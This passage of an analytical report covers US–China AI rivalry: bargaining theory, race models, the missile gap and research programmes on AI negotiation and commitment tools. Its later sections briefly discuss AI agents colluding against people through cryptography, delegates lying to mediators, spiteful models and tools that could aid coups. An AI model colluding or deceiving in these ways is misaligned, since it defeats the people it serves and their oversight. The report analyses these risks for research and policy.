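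*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) goes furthest in calling for an international consensus on managing computing power, data, algorithms and chips together. Its models are the World Trade Organization and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The UN agencies set standards for aircraft and ships but do not decide how many each country may have, whereas Washington and Beijing would need to agree on how many chips each may have.

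The essay on the AI windfall comes closest to describing a bargain between rivals. It suggests that the United States could share specialised defensive AI with competitors in return for promises to stop certain dangerous development and not to steal American models. China could halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if Washington broke the deal. This safeguard is sensible at first, but it would weaken every month because American models would keep improving while the Chinese programme stood still. The shared defences would also become outdated. The essay concedes that China may need a share of power as well as benefits, and that the commitment problem remains.

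Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue on moral grounds that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They distinguish this entitlement from a right to decide how the technology is governed, and do not detail how to provide the benefits. Their argument would not persuade a government that fears for its survival, but it could help leaders justify sharing in terms the other side can recognise as legitimate, which Goddard considers important.

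### What officials have ruled out

VOA reported before the Shenzhen summit that Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, and experts did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could bear.

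Washington has shown some flexibility by allowing some chip sales to China and offering to exchange testing methods. China suspended its ban on mineral exports only for a fixed period, which shows that a concession can be divided by time. Both governments are already trading concessions on parts of the competition, though neither has offered anything that would decide who leads.

### What AI could add

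A package covering 15 issues, with three possible terms for each, can take more than 14 million forms. An ordinary program could score them all in seconds if it knew what each government valued. AI would be more useful for proposing terms that nobody had listed, such as splitting an issue by date, region or type of model.

AI assistance could also help make large packages less fragile. If a deal has ten linked terms, each with a 95 per cent chance of holding for a year, and the deal collapses when any one fails, it has only about a 60 per cent chance of lasting the year. An AI system could search for packages made of smaller exchanges that are each worth keeping on their own, like the construction contracts. A quarrel over minerals would then not end the exchange of accident reports.

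Fearon cites the political scientist James Morrow's argument that private information can stop states from linking issues. For example, a government that offers computer chips to settle a dispute may look less willing to stand firm. An AI intermediary could propose the package itself without revealing whether either side had suggested it. But it could not make a legislature approve the deal or, if a dispute were settled by a random draw, stop the loser from fighting.

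### Finding out whether there is a price

Public claims that AI leadership is not negotiable are weak evidence that it is indivisible, because a government willing to trade part of it would also have reason to make them, to get better terms. Actual trades are better evidence. If Washington licensed better chips in return for inspected limits on Chinese training runs, it would show that both governments were willing to trade part of the lead. If they repeatedly refused deals that gave each side more than it could expect from racing, indivisibility would become a more plausible explanation, although distrust could also explain the refusals.

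Researchers could separate these explanations by asking retired American and Chinese officials to choose between packages. Some packages would include more chips or minerals, and others would include a public statement that the two countries are equal powers in AI. Sosis cites research finding that symbolic concessions, such as apologies, matter significantly in conflicts over sacred values. If officials who refused every material offer accepted the statement, the obstacle would be rank. Researchers would then tell half the officials to assume that an enforcer guaranteed every term. If that made them accept offers they had refused before, the obstacle would be commitment, as Powell argued.

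## Whether a clearer picture of relative power calms rivalry

Any bargain over chips, minerals or rank depends on what each government thinks it would get without one, and therefore on who it thinks is ahead. Better analysis, inspections and AI intermediaries could all help Washington and Beijing judge more accurately who is ahead. Scholars of war have long disagreed about whether more accurate judgments of relative power make rivals safer.

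### Agreement and alarm

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two states disagree about their relative strength, and end once the fighting has made them agree. He thought a lopsided balance of power was safer than an even one, because an even balance leaves more room for both sides to expect victory. If he is right, a reliable measure of relative strength should prevent wars.

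Thucydides blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on the growth of Athenian power and the fear it caused in Sparta. In 1958 the political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the leading one. In both accounts, states can go to war without misjudging the balance of power. Sparta saw Athenian power clearly enough, and a more accurate measure would not have eased its fear.

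Powell offered a way to reconcile the two views in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999). He found that the danger of war depends on the mismatch between each side's power and its share of the benefits under the existing arrangement. In a simplified version, war would cost B 0.1. It would cost A either 0.1 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only A knows which. B can either concede enough to satisfy A even if A's cost is 0.1, or refuse any change and risk war in that case.

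| A's chance of winning | A's present share | What happens | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | A has no reason to demand more | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | B concedes | 0% |
| 0.85 | 0.5 | B refuses | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.15 | B refuses | 50% |
| 0.85 | 0.8 | A has no reason to demand more | 0% |

In the third row, B would keep 0.25 by conceding but averages 0.275 by refusing, so it does better to refuse and risk war. The risk is the same in the fourth row, where the two sides are equally strong, and absent in the fifth, where A is much stronger. B runs this risk whenever A's chance of winning exceeds A's present share by more than 0.3. Once the gap passes 0.4, B also has to concede something, because otherwise even an A with the higher cost would fight. This dependence on the gap would help explain why statistical studies of past wars disagree about whether equal or unequal power is safer.

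Now suppose A has half the benefits and both governments put A's chance of winning a war at 0.6 when it is really 0.85. They are at peace, and an accurate report would bring a 50 per cent risk of war. If instead both believed 0.85 and the truth was 0.6, an accurate report would remove that risk. Accurate information therefore calms a rivalry when it shows that the existing arrangement roughly fits the balance of power, and unsettles it when it shows a mismatch.

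The existing arrangement in AI includes American limits on the chips China may buy. If a credible assessment showed that China had nearly caught up, Beijing would have a stronger case for demanding an end to those limits, and Washington would probably resist. An assessment showing a wide and stable lag would give Beijing less to threaten with.

### Safety against speed

Governments can also respond to news about a rival by changing how carefully they develop the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modelled this choice. Two states compete to build a dangerous technology, such as a new biological weapon or a powerful AI system. Each has a capability *x* between 0 and some maximum, and picks a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance is *k* = *x* − *s*. The first state wins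 with probability

*P* = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race, or how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. At an *m* of 6, a lead in performance of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95 per cent. (Decisiveness is the opposite of luck, which Roussel and colleagues called σ, though the two models measure capability on different scales.)

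The winner uses the technology. With probability *s* it works, and otherwise there is a disaster that hurts both states equally. Each state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a safe victory by its rival at 1 − η, where η stands for enmity. In the main example η is 0.9, so each state considers a rival's safe victory only slightly better than a disaster.

Emery-Xu and colleagues compared three settings. In the first, neither state knows its own capability or its rival's. In the private setting, each knows only its own, and in the public setting, each knows both. The differences are easiest to see when capabilities range up to 1.44, as in their example, and *m* is so high that the slightest lead decides the race.

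In the private setting, a state's safety is its capability divided by 1.9. A state with a capability of 1.33 chooses a safety of 0.7 whoever it faces, because it knows it is probably ahead. In the public setting, the leader's safety is its lead divided by 0.9, up to a maximum of 1. If the state with a capability of 1.33 learns that its rival has only 0.19, it raises its safety from 0.7 to 1. If it learns that its rival also has 1.33, both states cut their safety to zero and disaster is certain.

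The leader behaves this way to keep the laggard from overtaking it. Suppose the lead is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the laggard chooses 0.05. The laggard could overtake only by cutting its safety further, which would make winning worth less than 0.05 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the laggard, so it has no reason to try. With a smaller lead, the leader would have to take more risk to keep the laggard from trying to overtake.

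When luck matters more, the penalty for a close race is smaller. These are the risks of disaster in the public setting, worked out from the model's equations:

| Lead in capability | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 53% |
| 1 | 10% | 9% |

Whether disclosure helps on average depends on how often rivals turn out to be close and on how much risk they then take. In the main example, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the public setting is safer than the private one when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. The setting in which states know nothing is always at least as safe as the private one, because a state that has no idea whether it is strong or weak can't tell whether cutting corners would help it. The model's formula puts the risk in that setting at 1 per cent when *m* is 5 and 11 per cent when *m* is 10.

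For the extreme case where the slightest lead decides the race, they add a second condition, that disclosure is more dangerous only if capabilities vary widely enough. Their printed inequality puts the minimum range at about 2.8, but their equations for safety give about 1.44, so the inequality probably contains a mistake. At a range of 1.44, the risk is 49 per cent with or without disclosure. At a range of 2, it is 38 per cent with disclosure and 30 per cent without, because the rivals are seldom both weak but are still fairly often close in capability.

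The model assumes that capabilities are fixed, that everyone knows how decisive the race is, and that neither state can attack the other or sign an agreement. In the basic version only the winner's precautions matter, whereas American and Chinese developers both release powerful systems during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the race is more dangerous when both states' precautions matter. If they count equally, the formula for states that know nothing gives a safety level up to 45 per cent lower, because each state bears only part of the harm from its own haste.

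Decisiveness can also change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they spent heavily to build one first. The same could happen in AI research if developers found a reliable way to turn more computing power into AI systems that do research. Disclosing who is ahead would then be riskier than it is while everyone is still guessing.

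### Volunteers who could see their rival

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can follow a rival's progress. Their main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, recruited online. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company one step forward, while an unsafe choice moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round.

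Whoever was ahead at the end won £2, but a winner who had taken risks might lose everything. The chance of that loss was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group. Players chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the group with the lowest risk and 56 per cent in each of the other two.

Both predictions that Fernández Domingos and Han registered beforehand failed. People chose safe development no more often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and those who took more risk in a separate gamble were no more likely to choose unsafe development. The finding in the title comes from a later search through the data. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent in one version of the analysis (*p*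 = 0.048) and 21 per cent in another (*p* = 0.113).

Even this effect holds only in some circumstances. Adding up the coefficients in the first version shows that after both players had chosen unsafe development, each step of lead raised the odds of another unsafe choice by about 23 per cent. Players who were ahead had often got there by taking risks, and tended to keep taking them. The paper's title therefore overstates what the experiment found. A more consistent result was that players copied each other. When neither player was ahead, a player who had just chosen safe development had 80 to 90 per cent higher odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it.

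The copying in the experiment suggests that learning how a rival behaves may matter as much as learning who is ahead. If Beijing found out that an American company had skipped a safety test, Chinese companies might skip it too, and proof that the company had completed the test might encourage them to complete it as well. But the experiment did not test the effect of disclosure, because every player could see everything. The risk also fell only on the winner, whereas an AI disaster could hurt both countries.

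### When better advice leaves a side worse off

In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that correct information from a loyal source can still hurt the side that receives it. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues constructed two games in which an AI has this effect in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026). Each game has a defender, whom the AI aims to help, and an attacker who knows that the AI exists.

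In one game, an AI privately advises the defender, who can guess which of two equally likely situations it is in or decline to guess. Without the AI, the defender declines because a wrong guess would do it too much harm. The attacker picks the response that works best against a cautious defender, and the defender gets a payoff of 3. With truthful advice from the AI, the defender always guesses correctly, so the attacker switches to a response that works better against a well-informed defender, and the defender gets only 2.

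In the other game the AI can publish proof of whether the defender is strong or weak, which are equally likely. The attacker then chooses how to respond:

| Attacker's choice | If the defender is weak | If the defender is strong |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Defender gets 3, attacker gets 0 | Defender gets 3, attacker gets 2 |
| Attack on a small scale | Defender gets 2, attacker gets 2 | Defender gets 2, attacker gets 1 |
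| Attack on a large scale | Defender gets −10, attacker gets 3 | Defender gets 0, attacker gets −2 |

Without the AI, the attacker does best on average with a small attack, and the defender gets 2. With the AI, a strong defender always publishes the proof, and the attacker does not attack. If a defender publishes nothing, the attacker therefore knows it is weak and launches a large attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5.

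These games show that the harm is possible but not how often it would happen, since Mattsson and colleagues chose the payoffs to produce it. Still, a state that trails in AI would lose if disclosure unravelled as it does in the second game, so it has reason to oppose building any trusted tool for proving strength. Mattsson and colleagues note that an AI committed in advance to silence would avoid the loss. Two governments could do something similar by agreeing which tests nobody will run or publish, provided that neither could run them secretly and show the results later.

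### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. By 1961 satellite photographs had helped show that the United States was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues count 40 American missiles and 4 Soviet ones.

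Emery-Xu and colleagues use the episode as an example of the private setting. The Soviet government hoped that a show of strength would make the United States give up the race. But the Americans could not see the real numbers, feared that they were losing, and built as fast as they could. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that honest disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented the build-up.

Events after 1961 fit their argument less well. The United States knew by then that it was far ahead, but it kept building and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965. In their model, a leader that learns it has a wide lead can relax. But a real leader also has contracts to honour, voters who remember the earlier alarm and a rival that may catch up.

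On 21 October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric made the new estimate public. He told a business audience in Virginia that even after a surprise attack the United States could strike back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use in a first strike. Khrushchev already knew how few missiles he had. He learned from the speech that the Americans knew too, so his boasts could no longer win him concessions.

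The speech's effect is hard to judge. Khrushchev had been threatening to settle the status of Berlin on his own terms by the end of the year, but he dropped that deadline on 17 October, four days before the speech. The crisis faded over the following months. Then in May 1962 he decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, which brought the two countries closer to nuclear war than they had ever been.

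Historians disagree about whether the speech helped cause that decision. Michael Beschloss, in *The Crisis Years* (1991), thought it had humiliated Khrushchev and made him look for a dramatic way to recover. Vladislav Zubok and Constantine Pleshakov, who drew on Soviet archives in the 1990s, put more weight on Khrushchev's wish to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion. Khrushchev's biographer William Taubman thought the missiles were meant to solve several problems at once. Khrushchev said in his memoirs that his main aim was to defend Cuba, but added that the missiles would have evened the balance of power.

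These motives are hard to separate because the same missiles served them all, but the sequence fits Powell's account. Khrushchev had claimed a larger say in Berlin than his forces could support. Once the Americans saw through the bluff, he could lower his claims or find more power quickly, and within a year he had done some of both. A disclosure that exposes a rival's weakness may therefore bring a few quiet months, followed by a more dangerous attempt to catch up.

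### The alarm over Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that industry and government officials regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon. American and Chinese officials then quietly discussed reviving their talks on AI before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over the model in both capitals had prompted the discussions. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the Trump administration had earlier shown little interest in continuing his work.

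The change since the 2024 Geneva talks is the best evidence that the alarm mattered. Attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. But the summit was going ahead anyway, and the officials who credited Mythos were describing their own motives. Outside experts were also pressing for talks. A few days before the summit, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* that the model's release should lead the two governments to build a common understanding of the dangers before negotiating anything specific.

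Mythos revealed a new danger to both countries, since hackers could use such a model against banks and hospitals anywhere. It also revealed the size of the American lead. Daniel Remler, who took part in the Geneva talks as a State Department official, told the Los Angeles Times that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair", and that some had said they might never catch up. In the model of safety and speed, a wide lead and a worse disaster both make states more careful, so this episode can't show whether the lead or the danger brought the two governments together.

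The competition itself did not become calmer. The dialogue did not become formal until September, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Meanwhile, the dispute over distillation grew, and Beijing objected to measures that might stop it from catching up. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that the Washington summit in September ended without a formal AI agreement.

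Beliefs about whether a lead in AI would be decisive also seem to have limited what the talks could cover. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times in May that almost no American policymakers supported formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-take-all race. Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at the same institute, said the Chinese see several races and care more about putting AI to use across their economy. If both are right, evidence of an American lead would alarm Beijing less than evidence of an equal Chinese lead would alarm Washington.

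Each side can also use the talks for its own ends. Former American officials have argued that the talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing can learn about the United States in the same way, so both sides have reason to be guarded. The Los Angeles Times reported that past Chinese negotiators have stressed how far behind their country was in order to win concessions. Chinese negotiators might therefore cite a measured lag to argue for easing the chip limits.

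### When disclosure is likelier to help

A clearer picture of relative power is most likely to calm the rivalry if it shows a wide gap in a race where a lead of a few months would not decide the outcome, and if the side that is behind does not expect the gap to threaten its survival. It is most likely to intensify the rivalry if it shows a near tie in a race that a small lead would decide, or if it shows that power is about to shift, which can provoke a preventive attack.

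Published estimates put leading Chinese models between two and eight months behind. Nobody knows whether that is a near tie or a wide gap, because that depends on how much a small lead affects who wins. If AI systems soon take over AI research and turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear, telling both governments exactly where they stand would be dangerous. If progress is as gradual as Mazarr expects, it would probably help. This is a reason to exchange information early, while the result of the race still depends heavily on luck.

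Sharing information about the danger itself is probably safer. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that when states think a disaster would harm them more, their safety rises or stays the same in all three settings. There is no such guarantee for information about who is ahead. The two governments could therefore share evidence of accidents and failed safeguards before they compare capabilities, which is roughly what they have planned. However, Sullivan said the Chinese "naturally view" American proposals to limit a capability as a trap, so they may discount American warnings. Chinese engineers would find a dangerous failure more convincing if they could reproduce it on their own models.

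### Testing the effect of disclosure

The race game needs only a few changes to test disclosure directly. Researchers would let half the pairs see each other's progress and hide it from the rest. They would give some players a head start, so that some pairs start level and others far apart. A lottery weighted by progress would choose the winner, and in some pairs a small lead would improve the odds of winning much more than in others. A disaster would cost both players their earnings. The theory predicts that seeing the rival's progress will make level pairs less safe, especially when a small lead greatly improves the odds, and make unequal pairs safer.

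The effects may be modest. Detecting a difference as large as the one between the lowest-risk group and the others in the existing experiment would take about 145 players per group, and somewhat more because partners influence each other. Comparing eight combinations would therefore take well over a thousand people. At a few pounds each, that is cheap given the importance of the decisions the study would inform.

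Evidence from real developers would be more persuasive. Researchers could ask American and Chinese companies how long they tested each model before release, and check whether the tests became shorter after a rival published a strong result. They should separate cases where the result showed the rival had caught up from cases where the rival was still well behind. Companies may be unwilling to share these records, but outside evaluators such as the British and American AI institutes know how much time developers gave them for testing, and could publish the averages.

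## Research programmes to build bargaining tools

Washington and Beijing could use an AI to mediate between them or check their promises only if someone had already built tools that both trusted. Companies have little reason to build such tools for rival states. A few research organisations, a charity and a British public agency have begun related work. Most of it would help negotiators find deals or protect their secrets, and very little concerns promises that a stronger party could later break.

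### Finding deals

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks the order in which AI gains its abilities could decide whether the transition goes well. If a tool for verifying treaties would arrive four months after an AI that could upset the nuclear balance, speeding up the tool by six months would reverse the order. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people can often speed up a useful tool without anyone else's consent, whereas delaying a dangerous technology usually takes agreement. Forethought expects extra effort could bring profitable applications forward by only weeks or months, but less profitable ones by years. The argument is stronger for benchmarks and interfaces, which a small team can build, than for sealed computers that could resist an intelligence service.

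Forethought also suggested, as a rough judgement, that about 30 per cent of people working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) should already focus on useful AI applications. These include safety research and pandemic monitoring as well as bargaining.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes six tools, ordered roughly from most to least achievable with present technology. The first is software that helps a group reach a decision, and the last is confidential monitoring, which rival states probably need most.

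In the design for automated negotiation, each party's AI delegate learns what its owner wants and bargains through a neutral mediating system. The delegate returns with a proposal and explains what it would take to get more. Forethought accepts that a party will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies, but hopes for a design in which lying rarely helps, helps little, or helps only in circumstances that are hard to identify. Governments should not count on the last of these, because each would have its own AI systems to work out when to lie. Forethought also says that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and suggests starting with questions such as the temperature of an office.

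Its AI arbitrator would decide whether someone had broken a deal. Before the parties signed, it would check its reading of the contract with them. In a dispute, it would collect records, hear private evidence, explain its ruling and release any money held in escrow. Either side could pay for an appeal. Forethought notes that current systems cannot reliably settle conflicting evidence about events in the physical world. The design also relies on courts or automatic payments to enforce rulings, which would be of little use against a great power.

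Still, the arbitrator's first step could help American and Chinese officials. The arbitrator could apply a draft definition of a serious AI incident to 50 invented accidents, and the two governments would see where they disagreed with its rulings before they had to classify a real accident.

IFIT launched its initiative on AI and conflict resolution in August 2025, with technologists, diplomats and negotiators. It wants developers to change the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and it measures success by its own scores. The average score rose between its two tests, but developers were also improving their models for other reasons, so the rise does not show that IFIT influenced them. Better advice also does little to address the three causes of failed bargains.

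The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation involving AI, has given Harvard University $213,707 to study AI in humanitarian crisis negotiation until 2027. This research is relevant to private information as a cause of conflict, but only where the missing information is not the result of bluffing.

### Protecting secrets

The largest programme is *Scaling Trust*, run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British government set up to fund ambitious research. It has nearly £50 million to help AI agents negotiate and deal with each other securely. The programme pays for open-source tools, basic research and an Arena, a physical site in Britain where agents will run small businesses that trade, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will try to run successful businesses, while others will win rewards for exposing weaknesses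 in those businesses.

ARIA set out its reasoning in a programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026). The programme will mainly score agents on utility, meaning how well they complete their task, and security, meaning how well they keep to their owner's rules about what to protect. In one possible challenge, two agents earn points for finding the items that appear on both their private lists, and lose points if either learns anything else about the other's list.

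Two governments could use the same technique to compare lists of the software flaws they know about. A flaw on both lists threatens banks and hospitals in both countries, so the governments could ask the software's maker to fix it without revealing the rest of their lists. A government might cheat by listing flaws it only suspected, to find out whether its rival knew of them.

Progress so far is modest. ARIA planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to open it in early 2027. It has published an initial specification and completed a series of short exploratory projects.

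ARIA's research priorities have moved away from bargaining theory. The first version of its thesis, in November 2025, made the game theory of AI agents a main research theme. The February 2026 version replaced it with research on agents that design their own security protocols. Better security would help two parties that want to exchange secrets, but predicting whether they would tell the truth takes game theory.

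### Making promises binding

One of ARIA's exploratory projects dealt with enforcement. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro describes how he and his colleagues had AI agents negotiate contracts and write them as smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. He says nobody can undermine such enforcement, but gives no figures for how often the contracts worked.

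Smart contracts can't guarantee that an agreement will be kept, because their code can have flaws, a large enough group of users can overrule it, and it controls only what is on the ledger. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in a smart contract called The DAO and took about $50 million in digital currency. Most of the network's users then agreed to rewrite the ledger and return the money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI might cause, studies commitments between AI systems. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adapts Fearon's causes of war to very capable AI. It keeps private information and the inability to commit, and treats indivisible stakes as a cause only when the parties can't draw lots for them. It adds miscoordination, such as a clash between demands that both sides have locked in.

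Clifton also explains why better technology may come too late. AI systems might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can build successors that rivals could inspect. Even if the systems could build such successors, a developer in a close race might not spend the time on it.

He warns that a partial improvement in commitment tools could make conflict worse. Suppose a state that makes a threat gains 0.1 if its rival gives in, but loses 0.4 if the rival refuses and war follows. The state makes the threat only if the rival is more than 80 per cent likely to give in. With a weak commitment tool that chance might be 70 per cent, so the state makes no threat and there is no war. A better tool might raise the chance to 90 per cent, so the state makes the threat and runs a 10 per cent risk of war. The risk disappears only if the tool makes the rival certain to give in.

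The centre's main proposal is the safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. In the running example, A and B might each send a delegate committed to a demand, and go to war if the demands clash. The two governments could agree beforehand to replace the war with the earlier lottery for an indivisible prize, in which A has a 0.6 chance of winning. Each would gain 0.1 whenever the demands clashed, and nothing would change when they didn't.

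DiGiovanni points out in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that such changes don't shift bargaining power or require the parties to agree on what is fair. But the delegates would have to bargain as though a clash still meant war, or each might demand more. The loser would also have to honour the draw, the same commitment problem Powell found in lotteries. The idea therefore suits governments less well than AI systems that can bind themselves.

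Clifton describes the related idea of giving an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would respond to the threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against its owner. A rival might then make the harmless threat instead, and nobody would suffer if the rival carried it out.

The work is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk held a workshop in February on what AI companies could do, published its agenda in April and has reported first tests of how willing models are to make commitments (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026). *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) outlines further tests for bargaining behaviour that would rule out safe Pareto improvements. Success would mean that fewer models behave this way and that AI companies adopt the centre's proposals, but neither result would show that a government would keep its word.

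The Center on Long-Term Risk has also studied whether training a model on zero-sum games makes it spiteful, according to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). Spite in a delegate would make agreement harder. If each side in the running example valued the other's loss as much as its own gain, A would accept no less than 0.6 and B would concede no more than 0.6, so the bargaining range would shrink to a single point.

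### Where the effort goes

In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined ARIA, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and Google's charitable arm in a $10m call for research on the risks from large numbers of interacting AI agents (Hammond, 2026, *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*). One of the call's priorities is AI that helps people cooperate. The foundation's own grants are much smaller. They came to £657,000 in 2024, according to its *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, which acknowledges that the report covers the foundation's activities more than their effects. *Announcing the Safe Pareto Improvements (SPI) Fundamentals Program* estimates that the equivalent of only about 2.5 full-time staff work on safe Pareto improvements.

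| Programme | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling Trust | nearly £50m | Secure dealings between AI agents |
| Joint call of June 2026 | $10m | Risks from many interacting agents |
| Cooperative AI Foundation grants, 2024 | £657,000 | Cooperation involving AI |
| Safe Pareto improvements | about 2.5 full-time staff | Less destructive clashes between commitments |

The figures cover different periods and may overlap, since ARIA is a partner in the joint call, but the imbalance is still large. If researchers cost £150,000 a year each, 2.5 of them would cost £375,000 a year. ARIA would spend more than 40 times as much each year if it spread its budget over three years.

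ARIA does not divide its budget by cause of conflict, but its plans show where the money is likely to go. The Arena's builders could receive up to £10 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million to four to six tool-building teams, three research centres and up to 12 other research teams. All three named research themes in the thesis concern security. Negotiation is one of the two parts of the toolset that ARIA expects to emphasise, so finding deals gets a substantial share too. Commitments appear mainly as contracts between agents.

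Commercial funding probably widens the gap. Firms will pay for software that gets them better prices, and chipmakers will pay to develop sealed processors that attract customers. Nobody has a comparable commercial reason to work out how a country that wins the AI race could bind itself.

### Collusion and coups

Forethought warns that its tools could help AI companies collude against the public or a small group plot a coup. Plotters have bargaining problems much like those of rival states. An officer who wants to recruit others must reveal himself before he knows if they are willing. If he approaches ten colleagues and each has a 5 per cent chance of reporting him, the chance that at least one does is about 40 per cent. This danger now deters many plots. A confidential intermediary would reduce it by revealing the officers' answers only if all ten were willing.

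ARIA is similarly concerned that AI agents themselves might use cryptography to collude against people. Forethought adds that commitment tools could start a race to make credible threats, or lock in choices before people are wise enough to make them. The Cooperative AI Foundation is funding Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University to develop ways to measure AI's coercive capabilities, some of which also help to make promises credible.

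Forethought's main safeguard is to choose carefully which tools to build. It sees little potential for misuse in open group discussions, or in widely available software that looks for loopholes in constitutions and company charters. For confidential tools it suggests controlling who can see which information, but says it does not yet know which designs are best.

ARIA plans an oversight board drawn from universities, industry and civil society, and a ban on uses that could encourage surveillance. It also plans to publish most work after 60 days, with delays for dangerous flaws. The board would rule on changes to the contests, so it would have no say over what people did with the published tools. Publication stops a small group from keeping the best tools to itself, but it also makes them available to cartels.

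A narrower safeguard for treaty tools could be to keep the evidence secret but publish who used the system and what they agreed. Governments negotiating a public treaty would lose little, while plotters need to hide the deal itself. The rule would work only on machines whose operator enforced it, because anyone with the open-source code could remove the publishing step.

### A benchmark that rewards honest results

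The Arena will come closest to testing these tools with real money at stake, but its two main scores, utility and security, could reward bluffing. An agent that lies about the lowest price it would accept reveals no secrets and often gets a better price, so it can score well on both. But when everyone bluffs, some deals fail. A third score, for the share of the possible gain that all the parties captured together, would measure that loss.

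The organisers would need to know each party's true limits to calculate that score. In the earlier chip sale, a mediator that hears only the parties' claims can capture at most 84 per cent of the gain on average once both sides bargain shrewdly. If a tool scored 95 per cent, it would probably be because the players had not yet learned to lie. The organisers should therefore run many rounds, let players keep their winnings and check whether the score falls as players gain experience.

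Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator alongside an ordinary business arbitration. The AI would see the same confidential files, but only the human ruling would count. Unlike volunteers given invented secrets, the companies would have real secrets and real reasons to distort the truth.

Researchers could use diplomatic archives to run a similar test for states. They could give an AI mediator the positions that two governments stated in an old negotiation, then use the governments' secret instructions to their negotiators to judge whether both would have accepted the terms it proposed. They would need newly declassified cases, because the outcomes of famous ones are probably in the models' training data.

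None of ARIA's example challenges lets one party grow strong enough to ignore its contracts. In a late round, the organisers could give one team control of the Arena's payment system and see which agreements still hold. The result would be the first evidence from any of these programmes about the commitment problem that states face.

### Why governments may be slow to adopt the tools

Forethought expects diplomats to adopt these tools more slowly than businesses, which save money whenever a negotiation gets cheaper. Treaty monitoring benefits many countries, but the builder has to pay for the system upfront. Forethought therefore thinks monitoring will need public or philanthropic money, and that builders should start early because trust takes time to build.

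Neutrality is a harder problem between the United States and China. ARIA says that it can run a neutral testing ground, which no AI company could, but Beijing may disagree because Britain is an American ally. The contests are open to teams from any country and ARIA expects to publish most of the code, so Chinese engineers could attack the tools themselves. Beijing would probably learn more from their failure to break a tool than from a British certificate. But each government would have to wonder whether the other country's teams had reported the weaknesses they found, since a flaw might be worth more to an intelligence service than the prize.

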